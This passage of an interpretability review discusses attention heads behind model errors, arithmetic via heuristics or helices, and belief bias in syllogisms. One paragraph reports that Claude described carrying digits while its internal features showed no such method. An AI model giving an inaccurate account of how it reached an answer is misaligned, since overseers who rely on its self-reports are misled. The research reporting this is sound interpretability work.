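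In GPT-2 Medium, boosting RASteer's top ten heads gave about 100% accuracy on four marks. When Rai and colleagues also boosted five heads that patching had identified as important at earlier tokens, accuracy fell to 4%, and with ten such heads it was nearly zero. These heads can't add directly to the scores at the last token, so they affect the answer only by changing the inputs to later heads. Boosting them would have changed nothing if the later heads' contributions to the scores were independent of one another and of everything before them. The later heads seem to need inputs of roughly the same strength as in training, so amplifying a head can reduce accuracy even if the head is important for the right answer.

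No one has yet explained why GPT-2 Small fails on four closing parentheses. It has as many heads that are accurate on this sub-task as GPT-2 Medium, and its top heads have similar F1 scores.

### How much the boosting proves

GPT-2 XL's recovery is strong evidence that the model had information about the right answer but used it poorly. The easy sub-tasks stayed nearly perfect after boosting, so the boosted heads as a group must respond to the number of open parentheses. A head that promoted "))))" on every prompt could fix only the four-parenthesis sub-task and would lower accuracy on the easy ones.

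Correcting errors by amplifying a head's output is weaker evidence that faulty mechanisms caused them. Suppose the right answer scores 3, with one head contributing 2 of that, and a wrong answer scores 3.5. Multiplying that head's output by 1.5 raises the right answer to 4 and corrects the error. The correction works equally well whether faulty components had pushed the wrong answer up to 3.5 or the wrong answer's score was normal and some other component had failed to support the right one.

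Not all the boosted heads were sound by Rai and colleagues' own standard, either. Only four heads in GPT-2 XL reached 70% on more than one sub-task, so the other six in the top ten reached it on only one. In GPT-2 Small, only 12 heads reached 70% on any sub-task, so at least 48 of the 60 boosted heads reached it on none.

The term "faulty" is even looser because it covers every component that isn't sound. Some may have nothing to do with parentheses, and others may be useful in code unlike the templates. A component that keeps lowering the right token's score could also be keeping a stronger component from overshooting, as Ahmad and colleagues described. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their additive picture may miss components that suppress noise. They didn't remove the faulty components, so their results don't show whether the models need them.

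The templates also never close a parenthesis before the model has to answer, so the number of closing parentheses needed always equals the number of opening ones. A component that only counted opening parentheses, or even measured the length of the line, would get everything right. The line "print(str(454) + str(12" would be a conflict input, because it has three opening parentheses but needs only two closing ones. Without prompts like this, a head that is right on all four sub-tasks could still be using a shortcut. Rai and colleagues concede that synthetic data may exaggerate how well their method works.

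### Heads that copy false examples

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), an earlier study, removed heads, which gives more direct evidence about what causes errors. The models received prompts containing up to 40 solved examples of a classification task, followed by a new case. In some prompts, the labels were shifted so that every example was wrong in a consistent way, for instance with every vegetable labelled "sport". Averaged over 14 datasets, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, got 65.5% of cases right after correct examples and 37.4% after false ones.

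Applying the final readout to GPT-J's intermediate states gave similar accuracy with correct and false examples up to about layer 13, after which the two diverged. Switching off all the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy after false examples to 47.6% and lowered accuracy after correct ones by only about a percentage point. Switching off the late feed-forward layers instead made hardly any difference. In the larger GPT-NeoX, however, switching off the late heads slightly lowered accuracy after false examples.

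To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues looked for ones that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new case. They scored each head by

score = attention to same-class labels − (attention to other labels) / (number of classes − 1)

With three equally common classes, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the labels gives a third to the same class and two thirds to the other two combined, so it scores 1/3 − (2/3)/2 = 0. A head that gives 60% to the same class and 20% to the other two combined scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5.

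Halawi and colleagues picked GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads using only a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals. On average, these heads, which they call false induction heads, raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was about zero. Setting the five heads' outputs to zero closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false examples, averaged over the 14 datasets, and reduced accuracy only slightly after correct examples. Removing five random heads barely helped. The heads probably do something general, since they were picked using a toy dataset and the effect appeared on others.

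But these heads may copy labels in general, which is a fault only when the labels are false. After correct examples, the same heads would presumably promote the right answer. Removing them then does little harm because GPT-J can often classify the new case without copying. On a task with arbitrary labels, such as "A" for positive reviews and "B" for negative ones, GPT-J can learn what the labels mean only from the examples, so removing these heads could well do more harm. The heads are therefore separable from GPT-J's own classification of the new case, but calling them bad components would be misleading.

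More than 60% of the gap remained after the removal. Halawi and colleagues suggest they may have missed some of the components involved. They also note that setting a head's output to zero can disturb the model if that output is normally far from zero.

### Errors in long chains of steps

*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, from January 2026, looks for attention heads that cause errors when a problem needs more steps than the problems in the model's training data. In one of its seven tasks, a coin starts heads up, named people take turns flipping it or leaving it alone, and the model writes out each step to find which side faces up at the end. Adding people makes the problem longer without requiring a new skill.

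The researchers sorted each task's mistakes into roughly five to ten types and found that one or two types caused most of the decline in performance as problems got longer. In the coin task with 50 people, for example, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors were wrong names. The researchers could therefore focus on particular tokens and compare cases where the model wrote the right name with cases where it didn't.

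One of the two kinds of head they distinguished, answer-writing heads, adds information about the answer directly to the state at the last token. These heads are mostly in the middle and later layers. Six of the ten strongest were the same for correct and wrong predictions. When the model was about to make a mistake, the wrong and right tokens both ranked near the top in the output of two of these heads, at 2.5 and 4.3 on average.

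Processing heads act earlier and affect the answer indirectly. The researchers found them by switching off one head at a time at every token and measuring how much the probability of the model's original prediction changed. Some were necessary for any sensible prediction, and only the others split almost completely into correct heads and error heads. Switching off any one of four error heads raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. The unaltered answer-writing heads then favoured the right token too.

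This is a problem for judging heads by their votes. Rai and colleagues' method would count an answer-writing head as wrong on these inputs, although the same head gives the right answer once an earlier head is turned off. Some of the unreliable votes in the parentheses task could also come from faulty input to the head.

It may also be wrong to blame the error heads. Three of the four are in the first layer, where a head works only with the tokens and their positions, before the model has combined any of the steps. Such a head probably passes on information that later components misuse, rather than containing a mistaken line of reasoning itself.

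The researchers turned their findings into a method called test-time correction of reasoning (TCR), which intervenes while the model is writing. When the model is unusually uncertain about the next token, a small trained network picks three heads from a list of eight to ten. TCR switches off each of the three separately and takes a majority vote on the token. The table gives average accuracy on the seven tasks. Its last column gives the results when the researchers gave the method the exact locations of the errors.

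| Model | Original | TCR | TCR told where the errors are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

The gains are partial. LLaMA3 got none of the long multiplications right before or after the correction, even when the researchers supplied the error positions, so in that case the model may have had no correct process for the error heads to suppress.

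Two comparisons count against the possibility that almost any disturbance would sometimes improve the model's answers, simply because the model is uncertain. Forbidding the model's first choice and drawing another token helped only slightly on the coin task and made results much worse on multiplication. Choosing heads at random also worked less well than using the trained network.

If the heads did nothing but cause errors, an engineer could delete them permanently and would not need that network. Correct predictions did survive the loss of an error head, but those tests covered only the tokens where errors tend to occur. TCR switches heads off only at uncertain tokens and chooses them afresh each time. Neither result shows that the model could do without any of these heads permanently.

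## Arithmetic done by many partial rules

Boosting a few reliable heads fixed most unclosed parentheses but helped much less with arithmetic, possibly because no component of these models does arithmetic reliably. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models calculate with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each follow a simple rule about the numbers. The rules usually produce the answer in combination, though none does so alone.

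"Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics" studies Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, with no extra training on arithmetic. The prompts were bare calculations such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 that each fit in a single token. Most of the detailed results come from Llama3-8B, which correctly answered 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications.

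### From the whole model to 3,200 neurons

To find the parts involved, Nikankin and colleagues patched the output of one head or feed-forward layer at a time from another calculation, such as "21 + 17 =", into a run on "226 − 68 =". They measured the effect as

effect = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′))/P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r))/P\*(r)]

where r is the right answer (158), r′ is the answer to the other calculation (38), and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the replacement. If the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and that of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the effect is ½ × (4 + 3) = 3.5.

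The few attention heads that matter mostly copy information. One attends to the first number, one to the operator and one to the second number, and each adds what it finds to the state at the equals sign. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. The feed-forward layers then do most of the calculating. A linear classifier could not read the answer from the state at the equals sign until layer 16, halfway through the network.

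To test this circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every component outside it with that component's average output. They then divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit, and rescaled the result so that the full model scores 1 and a model with every component replaced in this way scores 0. The circuit scored 0.96. A right answer that comes a close second still scores nearly 1, so this doesn't mean that 96% of the answers stayed right.

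Within each of the later layers, 200 neurons (about 1.5%) were enough to keep this score high. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operator, roughly 45% of which were important only for that operator.

### Sorting neurons into rules

Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each neuron fired for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed stripes, blocks or grids. From these they drew up five types of rule:

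- **Range:** a number or the result lies in some interval. One neuron fires for subtractions with results between 150 and 180.
- **Remainder:** a number or the result leaves a certain remainder. One neuron fires when either number in an addition leaves 2 after division by 5.
- **Digit pattern:** a number or the result has certain digits in certain places, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- **Identical numbers:** both numbers are the same. In subtraction, one such neuron promotes 0.
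- **Several results:** the answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers. This type occurs only in division.

Some neurons respond to the result and directly promote matching answers. Others respond to just one of the two numbers and often pass information to later layers instead.

To decide whether a neuron follows a rule, the researchers compared a list of all the prompts the rule covers with an equally long list of the prompts where the neuron is strongest. For neurons that promote answers directly, the measure of strength also includes how much the neuron's output vector favours the right answer. If the lists overlapped by at least 60%, the researchers labelled the neuron with that rule. They labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons this way, some with several rules.

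A label means more for some rules than for others. Of the 45,451 subtractions with numbers from 0 to 300 and no negative result, 4,216 have a result between 150 and 180. A neuron unrelated to this range would overlap with it by about 9%, so an overlap of 60% is impressive. But about half of all subtractions start with an even number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would overlap with that rule by about 50%.

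### How the votes pick 158

For "226 − 68 =", the first feed-forward layer adds facts about each number to its token. One neuron in this layer fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another fires for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Attention heads copy these facts to the equals sign, where neurons in later layers respond to combinations of them.

The table shows how three rules about the result could determine the answer. The range rule comes from a neuron that Nikankin and colleagues describe for this calculation. The other two rules are examples of the digit patterns they describe. Giving each rule one vote is a simplification.

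| Rule | 158 | 157 | 168 | 258 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Last digit is 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Every rule promotes more wrong answers than right ones. The range rule alone promotes 31 numbers, 30 of which are wrong. Rai and colleagues would call this noisy promotion, but it does no harm here because the right answer is the only one that all the rules promote.

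### Removing rules, and why some sums fail

If the labels are right, removing the neurons for a rule should mainly harm the calculations that the rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues set each rule's neurons to zero and tested 100 prompts that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't, all of which the model had answered correctly. On the covered prompts, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and on the others it generally fell less. They say the drop wasn't larger because some neurons don't fire on prompts that their rule covers, and because several other rules also support each answer.

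In a second experiment, the researchers worked out which rules apply to a prompt, then removed the neurons that best match those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons matched to rules that don't apply. This is the best evidence for their account, since the labels predict which neurons a particular calculation needs.

The model might get a calculation wrong because too few rules cover it, or because the rules that cover it add too little to the right answer's logit. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right and 50 wrong calculations. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. But those neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's logit, so they favour the second.

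That difference is small, and the measurement covers only the right answer's total. In the table, 168 could end up with a higher total than 158 because 158's total is low or because other components add too much to 168. The measurement can't detect the second kind of error.

The researchers also checked whether the rules had replaced an older mechanism during training, as the general rule replaced memorised answers in the small grokking networks. They found no such mechanism in Pythia. The final set of rule-following neurons built up gradually, and removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they tested. But they started at step 23,000 of 143,000, because the model did badly at arithmetic before that, so an earlier replacement remains possible. Even the fully trained Pythia got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right.

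### Two paths for 36 + 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar division of work in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum and another finds its last digit. The researchers traced these paths with attribution graphs, so the features described below belong to a replacement model that approximates Haiku.

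On the first path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to one for that pair of endings, and then to one for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is only 3 away from 92, while 85 is 7 away, so the two paths together select 95. (The graph also has a path of intermediate precision.)

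The model needs the middle step because a single feature can't recognise an exact sum directly from the two numbers. Suppose a feature adds an input p(x) from the first number to an input q(y) from the second, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. To fire for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it needs p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) to each exceed the threshold. But p(1) + q(3) and p(2) + q(4) add up to the same combined total as those two, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, and the feature would wrongly fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Features for a pair of endings avoid this problem because each covers only one cell of the addition table.

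To test the graph, the researchers reversed some features in the model. Reversing "ends in 6" on the first number left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as expected if it kept the size of the sum but took the last digit from 9 + 9. But reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Reversing the features for rough size disturbed the estimate but not the last digit. The two paths are therefore largely separable, but neither is the good or bad one.

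A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5, so the last-digit path isn't a shortcut either. The feature for 6 + 9 also fires outside plain arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction became 1998.

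When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had found 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for that conversation showed the same features as before and no sign of this schoolbook method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help.

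### Addition by rotation in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a rival account, in which models use a version of the rotation method from grokked modular addition. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three, the state at a number's token represents the number as a position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this representation a generalised helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

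To add 36 and 59, the model would turn each circle by both numbers. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 6/10 of a turn and 59 is at 9/10. Together they make one and a half turns and end at 5/10, the position of all numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the result is 95/100 of a turn.

Suppose that, as in the small grokked networks, the model scores each candidate by the cosine of its angle from this result. (The example gives each circle equal weight and leaves out the line.)

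| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The three small circles can't distinguish 85 from 95, and the large one hardly distinguishes 94 from 95. The large circle therefore serves the same purpose as Claude's rough estimate, and the small ones give the last digit.

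To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark took a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced that number's state with one calculated from the helix formula for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the right number's actual state. The helix has nine dimensions, and keeping only the nine directions in which the states vary most raised the logit by less, 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

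In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers also modelled the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons as sums of waves plus a linear term. When they put these modelled values into GPT-J and set every other neuron to its average value, the model performed about 75% as well as it did with the real values.

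Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the layers turn two helices into the helix of the sum, which is the most important step in their account. They suspect the layers use trigonometric identities, but they allow that the method may be one of several working together. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum had less influence than in the other models. The helix also did worse than the nine-direction comparison on integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so it can't replace the bag of heuristics as an account of all arithmetic.

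### Whether the two accounts conflict

For addition, the two accounts may largely describe the same neurons. If a neuron fires most when the sum leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, Nikankin and colleagues would label it with a remainder rule, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would fit it with a wave of period 5. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) shows how such neurons can combine to give a more precise result in a Llama model answering questions such as what time it is four hours after 18:00. Six neurons with period 5 each contribute a vector, and the sum of these vectors points roughly to the answer's remainder after division by 5. Each neuron looks like a partial rule when examined alone, but together they approximately carry out one step of the rotation method.

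In a similar earlier case with much smaller networks, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the "clock" and the "pizza", which researchers had treated as rival algorithms for modular addition, both carry out a single, more abstract algorithm.

Removing neurons doesn't distinguish a bag of heuristics from a group of neurons that jointly represent a remainder. If six neurons represent the remainder together and one of them fires most for a remainder of 2, then removing that neuron should do the most damage to sums with that remainder, which is also what a bag of heuristics predicts. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which explains how models compare measurements by combining imperfect cues, acknowledges that this kind of account doesn't uniquely identify the mechanism.

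Some disagreement remains. Claude has useful features that waves don't describe, such as those for numbers that start with certain digits. The two teams also tested different behaviour in GPT-J, which got 80.5% of sums right for Kantamneni and Tegmark, who used numbers below 100 and added instructions to the prompt, but only 23% for Nikankin and colleagues, who used bare prompts and numbers up to 300. GPT-J could be using a fairly general method for the easier sums and a patchier set of rules for the rest.

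### Carries in longer sums

Short sums are a poor test of whether a model has a general method, because enough partial rules can cover all of them. The schoolbook method also relies on memorised facts (the table of one-digit sums), but its carrying rule works for numbers of any length, whereas a neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with adding 30-digit numbers.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that all the leading models it tested added badly as the numbers got longer. In most errors, the model either shifted a number sideways, so that the digits no longer lined up, or got a close carry wrong, for instance by carrying when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10. These two mistakes accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

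A rough estimate should fail on close carries, because 9 and 10 are neighbours but only 10 needs a carry. In the 36 + 59 example, too, if the estimate were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which has the right last digit but the wrong tens digit.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds a similar pattern inside models that add three numbers. A small network could usually recover the total of a column's digits from the model's last layer, even when the model answered wrongly. Most errors therefore came from the carry, although a minority seem to be mistakes in adding the column.

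However, these results don't clearly favour partial rules. The close-carry errors in *AI-rithmetic* roughly fit a model in which each close carry fails independently with probability p, so a sum with n close carries is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2%, a sum with 20 close carries is correct 67% of the time. A single carrying mechanism that occasionally fails would produce the same curve. How a model splits long numbers into tokens also matters, and both Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect different methods in models that read one digit at a time.

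### Is everything a bag of heuristics?

Some writers on interpretability have proposed that a neural network is nothing but a bag of heuristics, whatever the task. One proponent defines a heuristic as a simple, local and understandable function that the network learned from its training data. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. Nikankin and colleagues cite some evidence from outside arithmetic, a network that predicts legal moves in a board game using many such rules. But simple rules are the easiest thing for researchers to find, as the proponent admits, so the evidence would probably look like this even if networks contained much else.

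The main objection is that the thesis predicts nothing, because anyone can break any computation down into simple functions if they may use as many as they like. The proponent replies that the thesis does make a testable claim, which is that people will be able to understand the resulting description. A critic answers that this doesn't follow from the definition, since a computer made of billions of logic gates isn't easy to understand even though each gate is.

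The critic also suggests making the thesis testable by adding numerical limits, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five earlier ones and influences fewer than five later ones. The proponent prefers to wait for more experiments before committing to such limits.

GPT-4 can decode text in which every letter has been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but how it does this is disputed. It does unusually well with shifts of 13, the most common online, and otherwise does better with small shifts than with large ones. One commenter sees the better results on small shifts as evidence of a general, step-by-step method that becomes less reliable with more steps. The proponent answers that the model may have a heuristic for shifting a letter by one place and only a limited ability to repeat it. Both explanations fit the results, and the proponent concedes that the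 second might also count as an algorithm.

This objection applies much less to the claim about arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues named their types of rule and predicted which calculations would become less accurate when they removed particular neurons. The 9% of neurons that fit no type show that the scheme isn't so loose that every neuron fits it.

### Errors as gaps and miscounts

If the thesis holds for a task, the model has no component that reasons well about it. The model is then sound on that task only in the sense that its rules together give the right answer across the whole intended range. Llama3-8B comes close to this for adding numbers up to 300, although none of its neurons can add.

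Errors don't come from a biased component either. In the example of 226 − 68, suppose the model has no neuron for a tens digit of 5. Then 158 and 168 tie with two votes each, and any small contribution from elsewhere could produce the wrong answer. The same error could occur if the neuron exists but fires too weakly, and something else adds slightly more to 168. Nikankin and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong calculations points to weak firing rather than missing neurons.

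The range rule and the last-digit rule both supported 168, and both are correct, so deleting either wouldn't be a sensible repair. An engineer would have to add missing rules or adjust the strength of existing ones, and a change that fixes one calculation could easily break others that had been right by a narrow margin. Nikankin and colleagues doubt that steering can make such repairs well, and suggest that better arithmetic may require changes to how researchers design and train models.

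## Syllogisms judged by whether the conclusion is believable

Llama3-8B does arithmetic by combining rules that are all relevant to the answer. But when language models judge arguments, many of their errors come from relying on whether the conclusion is true, which has no bearing on whether the argument is valid.

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever both premises are true. The argument "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore, some dogs are cats" is valid. Its first premise is false, but if every canine were both a cat and a dog, some dogs would be cats. The argument "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore, some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the premises don't determine whether any dogs are canines.

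Both examples come from *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025), which counts a conclusion as plausible if it is true in the real world. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) defines a content effect as content improving reasoning by supporting the right answer, or worsening it by conflicting with that answer. Psychologists call this belief bias when it occurs in syllogisms. Valid arguments with plausible conclusions and invalid ones with implausible conclusions are agreement inputs, and the other two combinations are conflict inputs.

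### One system or two in people

In 1983 Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. The table shows how often people accepted four of the arguments, as reported by Mugg (2015), in *How Many Minds Do We Need?*

| Conclusion | Valid argument | Invalid argument |
|---|---|---|
| "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" (believable) | 92% | 92% |
| "Some cigarettes are not addictive" (unbelievable) | 46% | 8% |

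Validity made a difference of 38 points when the conclusion was unbelievable, but none when it was believable. The participants could therefore recognise a bad argument to some extent, but they seem to have checked the logic only when they did not believe the conclusion.

The most influential explanation is that people reason in two ways. System 1 is fast and automatic, while System 2 is slow and follows rules. In one version, people don't use System 2 if the fast answer looks right. In another, both systems run at once and people often give the fast answer. In either version, limiting slow thinking should increase belief bias. Evans and Curtis-Holmes found more bias when people had only ten seconds to answer. De Neys asked people to remember a pattern of dots while they reasoned. Harder patterns lowered their accuracy on problems where logic and believability conflict, but not on problems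 where they agree. This is only one kind of deficit, however, and the conflict problems may simply be harder.

Brain imaging comes closer to a double dissociation. Goel and colleagues reported in 2000 that syllogisms about familiar things activated a network in the left temporal lobe, while syllogisms of the same form without such content activated a parietal network. In 2003 Goel and Dolan found more activity in the right lateral prefrontal cortex when people gave the logical answer despite a conflicting belief, and more in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when they followed the belief instead. But a scan only shows which areas are active, and one reasoning system could use different areas when the words have meaning.

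Critics of the two-system theory accept most of these findings but explain them differently. Osman argued that a single system would produce them if its processing varied by degree, from implicit to explicit. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, and sometimes the same rules. Mugg compares a reasoner to a car stopped on a hill, which is disposed both to roll back and to drive forward, depending on what the driver does. He also notes that extra time reduces belief bias only up to a point. Two-system theorists must therefore add that the slow system makes mistakes too, and he thinks a one-system theory could use the same explanation.

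Mugg concedes that two-system theorists can also talk about opposing dispositions, so the behavioural evidence does little to settle whether reasoning involves two systems. The names "System 1" and "System 2" can also mislead. Korteling, Brouwer and Toet (2018), in *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias*, note that psychologists adopted them as convenient labels, not as names for actual brain systems. They trace many biases to general properties of neural networks, such as the tendency to associate things that occur together.

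Language models show a similar bias. Lampinen and colleagues gave newly written syllogisms to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2. The people and all the models were more accurate when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion, and their main error was accepting invalid arguments because the conclusions were believable. On much easier inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, the researchers detected no effect of content on accuracy. Content may therefore matter mainly when the logic is difficult.

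### A circuit that suppresses the repeated term

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the attention heads behind syllogisms in GPT-2 Medium. They started with letters, so that belief couldn't play a role. The model had to complete prompts like "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right answer is C, and the tempting wrong one is B, the middle term, which appears in both premises. The researchers measured

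difference = logit of C − logit of B

so a positive value means that the model prefers the right answer. They describe a mechanism with four parts:

1. **Repetition.** Some heads in layers 9 to 12 attend from the end of the prompt to the first B. "A are" came before B in the first premise, so these heads promote B again.
2. **Duplication.** Four heads in layers 5 to 7 detect that the B in the second premise has already appeared.
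3. **Suppression.** Layer 11, head 10, which Kim and colleagues call head 11.10, moves information about B to the position of C in the second premise. There it writes a signal that lowers B's logit.
4. **Moving.** Later heads carry the information from that position to the end of the prompt, where C overtakes B.

To find head 11.10, the researchers changed the second B to a new letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are". This makes B the right answer instead of C. When they patched activations from the original prompt into the changed one, head 11.10 was one of two heads that stood out for restoring the preference for C. They also calculated the head's output for each of the 26 letters and found that it strongly lowered the logit of whichever letter it attended to.

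Head 11.10 probably doesn't use the error that it helps to correct, so the circuit is less like the layered toy network than Kim and colleagues' description of it as a form of error correction suggests. The head acts at the C in the second premise, while the repetition error arises several tokens later, at the end of the prompt, and GPT-2 can't pass information back to earlier tokens. The error and the correction seem to arise separately and combine at the last token. This is closer to the additive toy network than to BERT, where removing the word-matching heads also removed the correction.

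It is less clear that the circuit is a sound mechanism. In these prompts, the right answer is always the term that appears only once in the premises and isn't the subject of the conclusion. A rule that suppresses the repeated term would therefore get every prompt right without any logic. "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" would be a useful conflict input, because the rule would suppress B and answer C, but "all A are C" doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism differs from how a human expert would apply abstract rules.

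They also tested all 15 types of syllogism that are valid whether or not the things they mention exist. The circuit was necessary and sufficient in all four types where GPT-2 Medium was at least 60% accurate. None of these four contains "no" or "not". On the types that contain either word, the model's accuracy ranged from 4% to 59%.

### What changes with real words

Kim and colleagues tested whether the circuit was necessary by ablating its heads (replacing their outputs with average outputs) from the later layers to the earlier ones, and the model's preference for the right answer fell. To test whether the circuit was sufficient, they ablated all the heads outside it and put the circuit's heads back step by step. This fully restored the original preference when the syllogisms used letters. It also worked when they used numbers instead of letters, or "Each A is B" instead of "All A are B".

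These tests involved only attention heads and left the feed-forward layers intact, so the circuit isn't a complete account of how the model gets its answer. The measure is an average over 90 prompts, so a circuit can match the model's average while getting different prompts right than the model does.

The researchers then replaced the letters with words. In one set the premises were true, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." In the other, at least one premise was false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." The circuit was necessary for both sets but sufficient only for the first, because with false premises the circuit alone didn't restore the model's original preference.

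Kim and colleagues conclude that additional heads, which carry world knowledge, contaminate the circuit. The failure of sufficiency fits this conclusion poorly. In the pilot example, world knowledge favours the wrong answer, since pilots are people. If the additional heads only promoted such answers, removing them should strengthen the preference for "blond". Instead, the circuit alone did worse than the full model. The heads outside the circuit must therefore have helped as a group, unless averaging so many heads disturbed the model in some other way.

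Their other, more direct test changes only the subject, for example from pilots to some other group, which should make no difference to whether the last word is "blond" or "people". With letters, the change shifted the average difference by 0.00. With words, the difference fell by 0.66 on average, which Kim and colleagues report as a change of 300%. That percentage is so large partly because the original difference was only about 0.22 (0.66 divided by 3). The effect also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.27. Still, the model clearly uses the meaning of the subject when it should ignore it.

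Neither result shows which heads carry the unwanted knowledge. Kim and colleagues did not remove a set of knowledge heads and check whether the bias disappeared. When they looked for the heads that move information to the end of the prompt, the pattern was noisier with words than with letters. This is consistent with more heads being involved, but it doesn't identify a separate group.

Larger GPT-2 models suppressed the middle term similarly, but their heads interacted in more complicated patterns. Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B also had compatible circuits, while two small Qwen2.5 models suppressed the middle term at the last token. The correction could depend on the error at that position, so the argument that the correction and the error are separate may not extend to the Qwen models. Llama's accuracy was lower with false premises than with true ones (70% versus 81%), but Pythia-410M's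 was higher (51% versus 40%).

### Measuring the bias in larger models

Kim and colleagues studied how a model completes a valid argument. Bertolazzi and colleagues asked ten models to judge whether an argument is valid, so a model could err by accepting an invalid argument or by rejecting a valid one. The models were from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 32 billion weights. The test used 1,280 syllogisms built from ten sets of terms, one of which was labradors, dogs and canines. Half of the syllogisms had plausible conclusions and half had implausible ones.

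Their measure of the content effect is

CE = ½ × [(valid plausible − valid implausible) + (invalid implausible − invalid plausible)]

where each term is the accuracy on that group. This equals the average accuracy on agreement inputs minus the average accuracy on conflict inputs. A model that judged only by plausibility would score 1, and a model that ignored plausibility would score 0. The people's answers to the four arguments about cigarettes give 0.65.

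The table shows percentages for two of the models. "Direct" means the model answered immediately, and "steps" means it wrote out a chain of thought first.

| | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, steps | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
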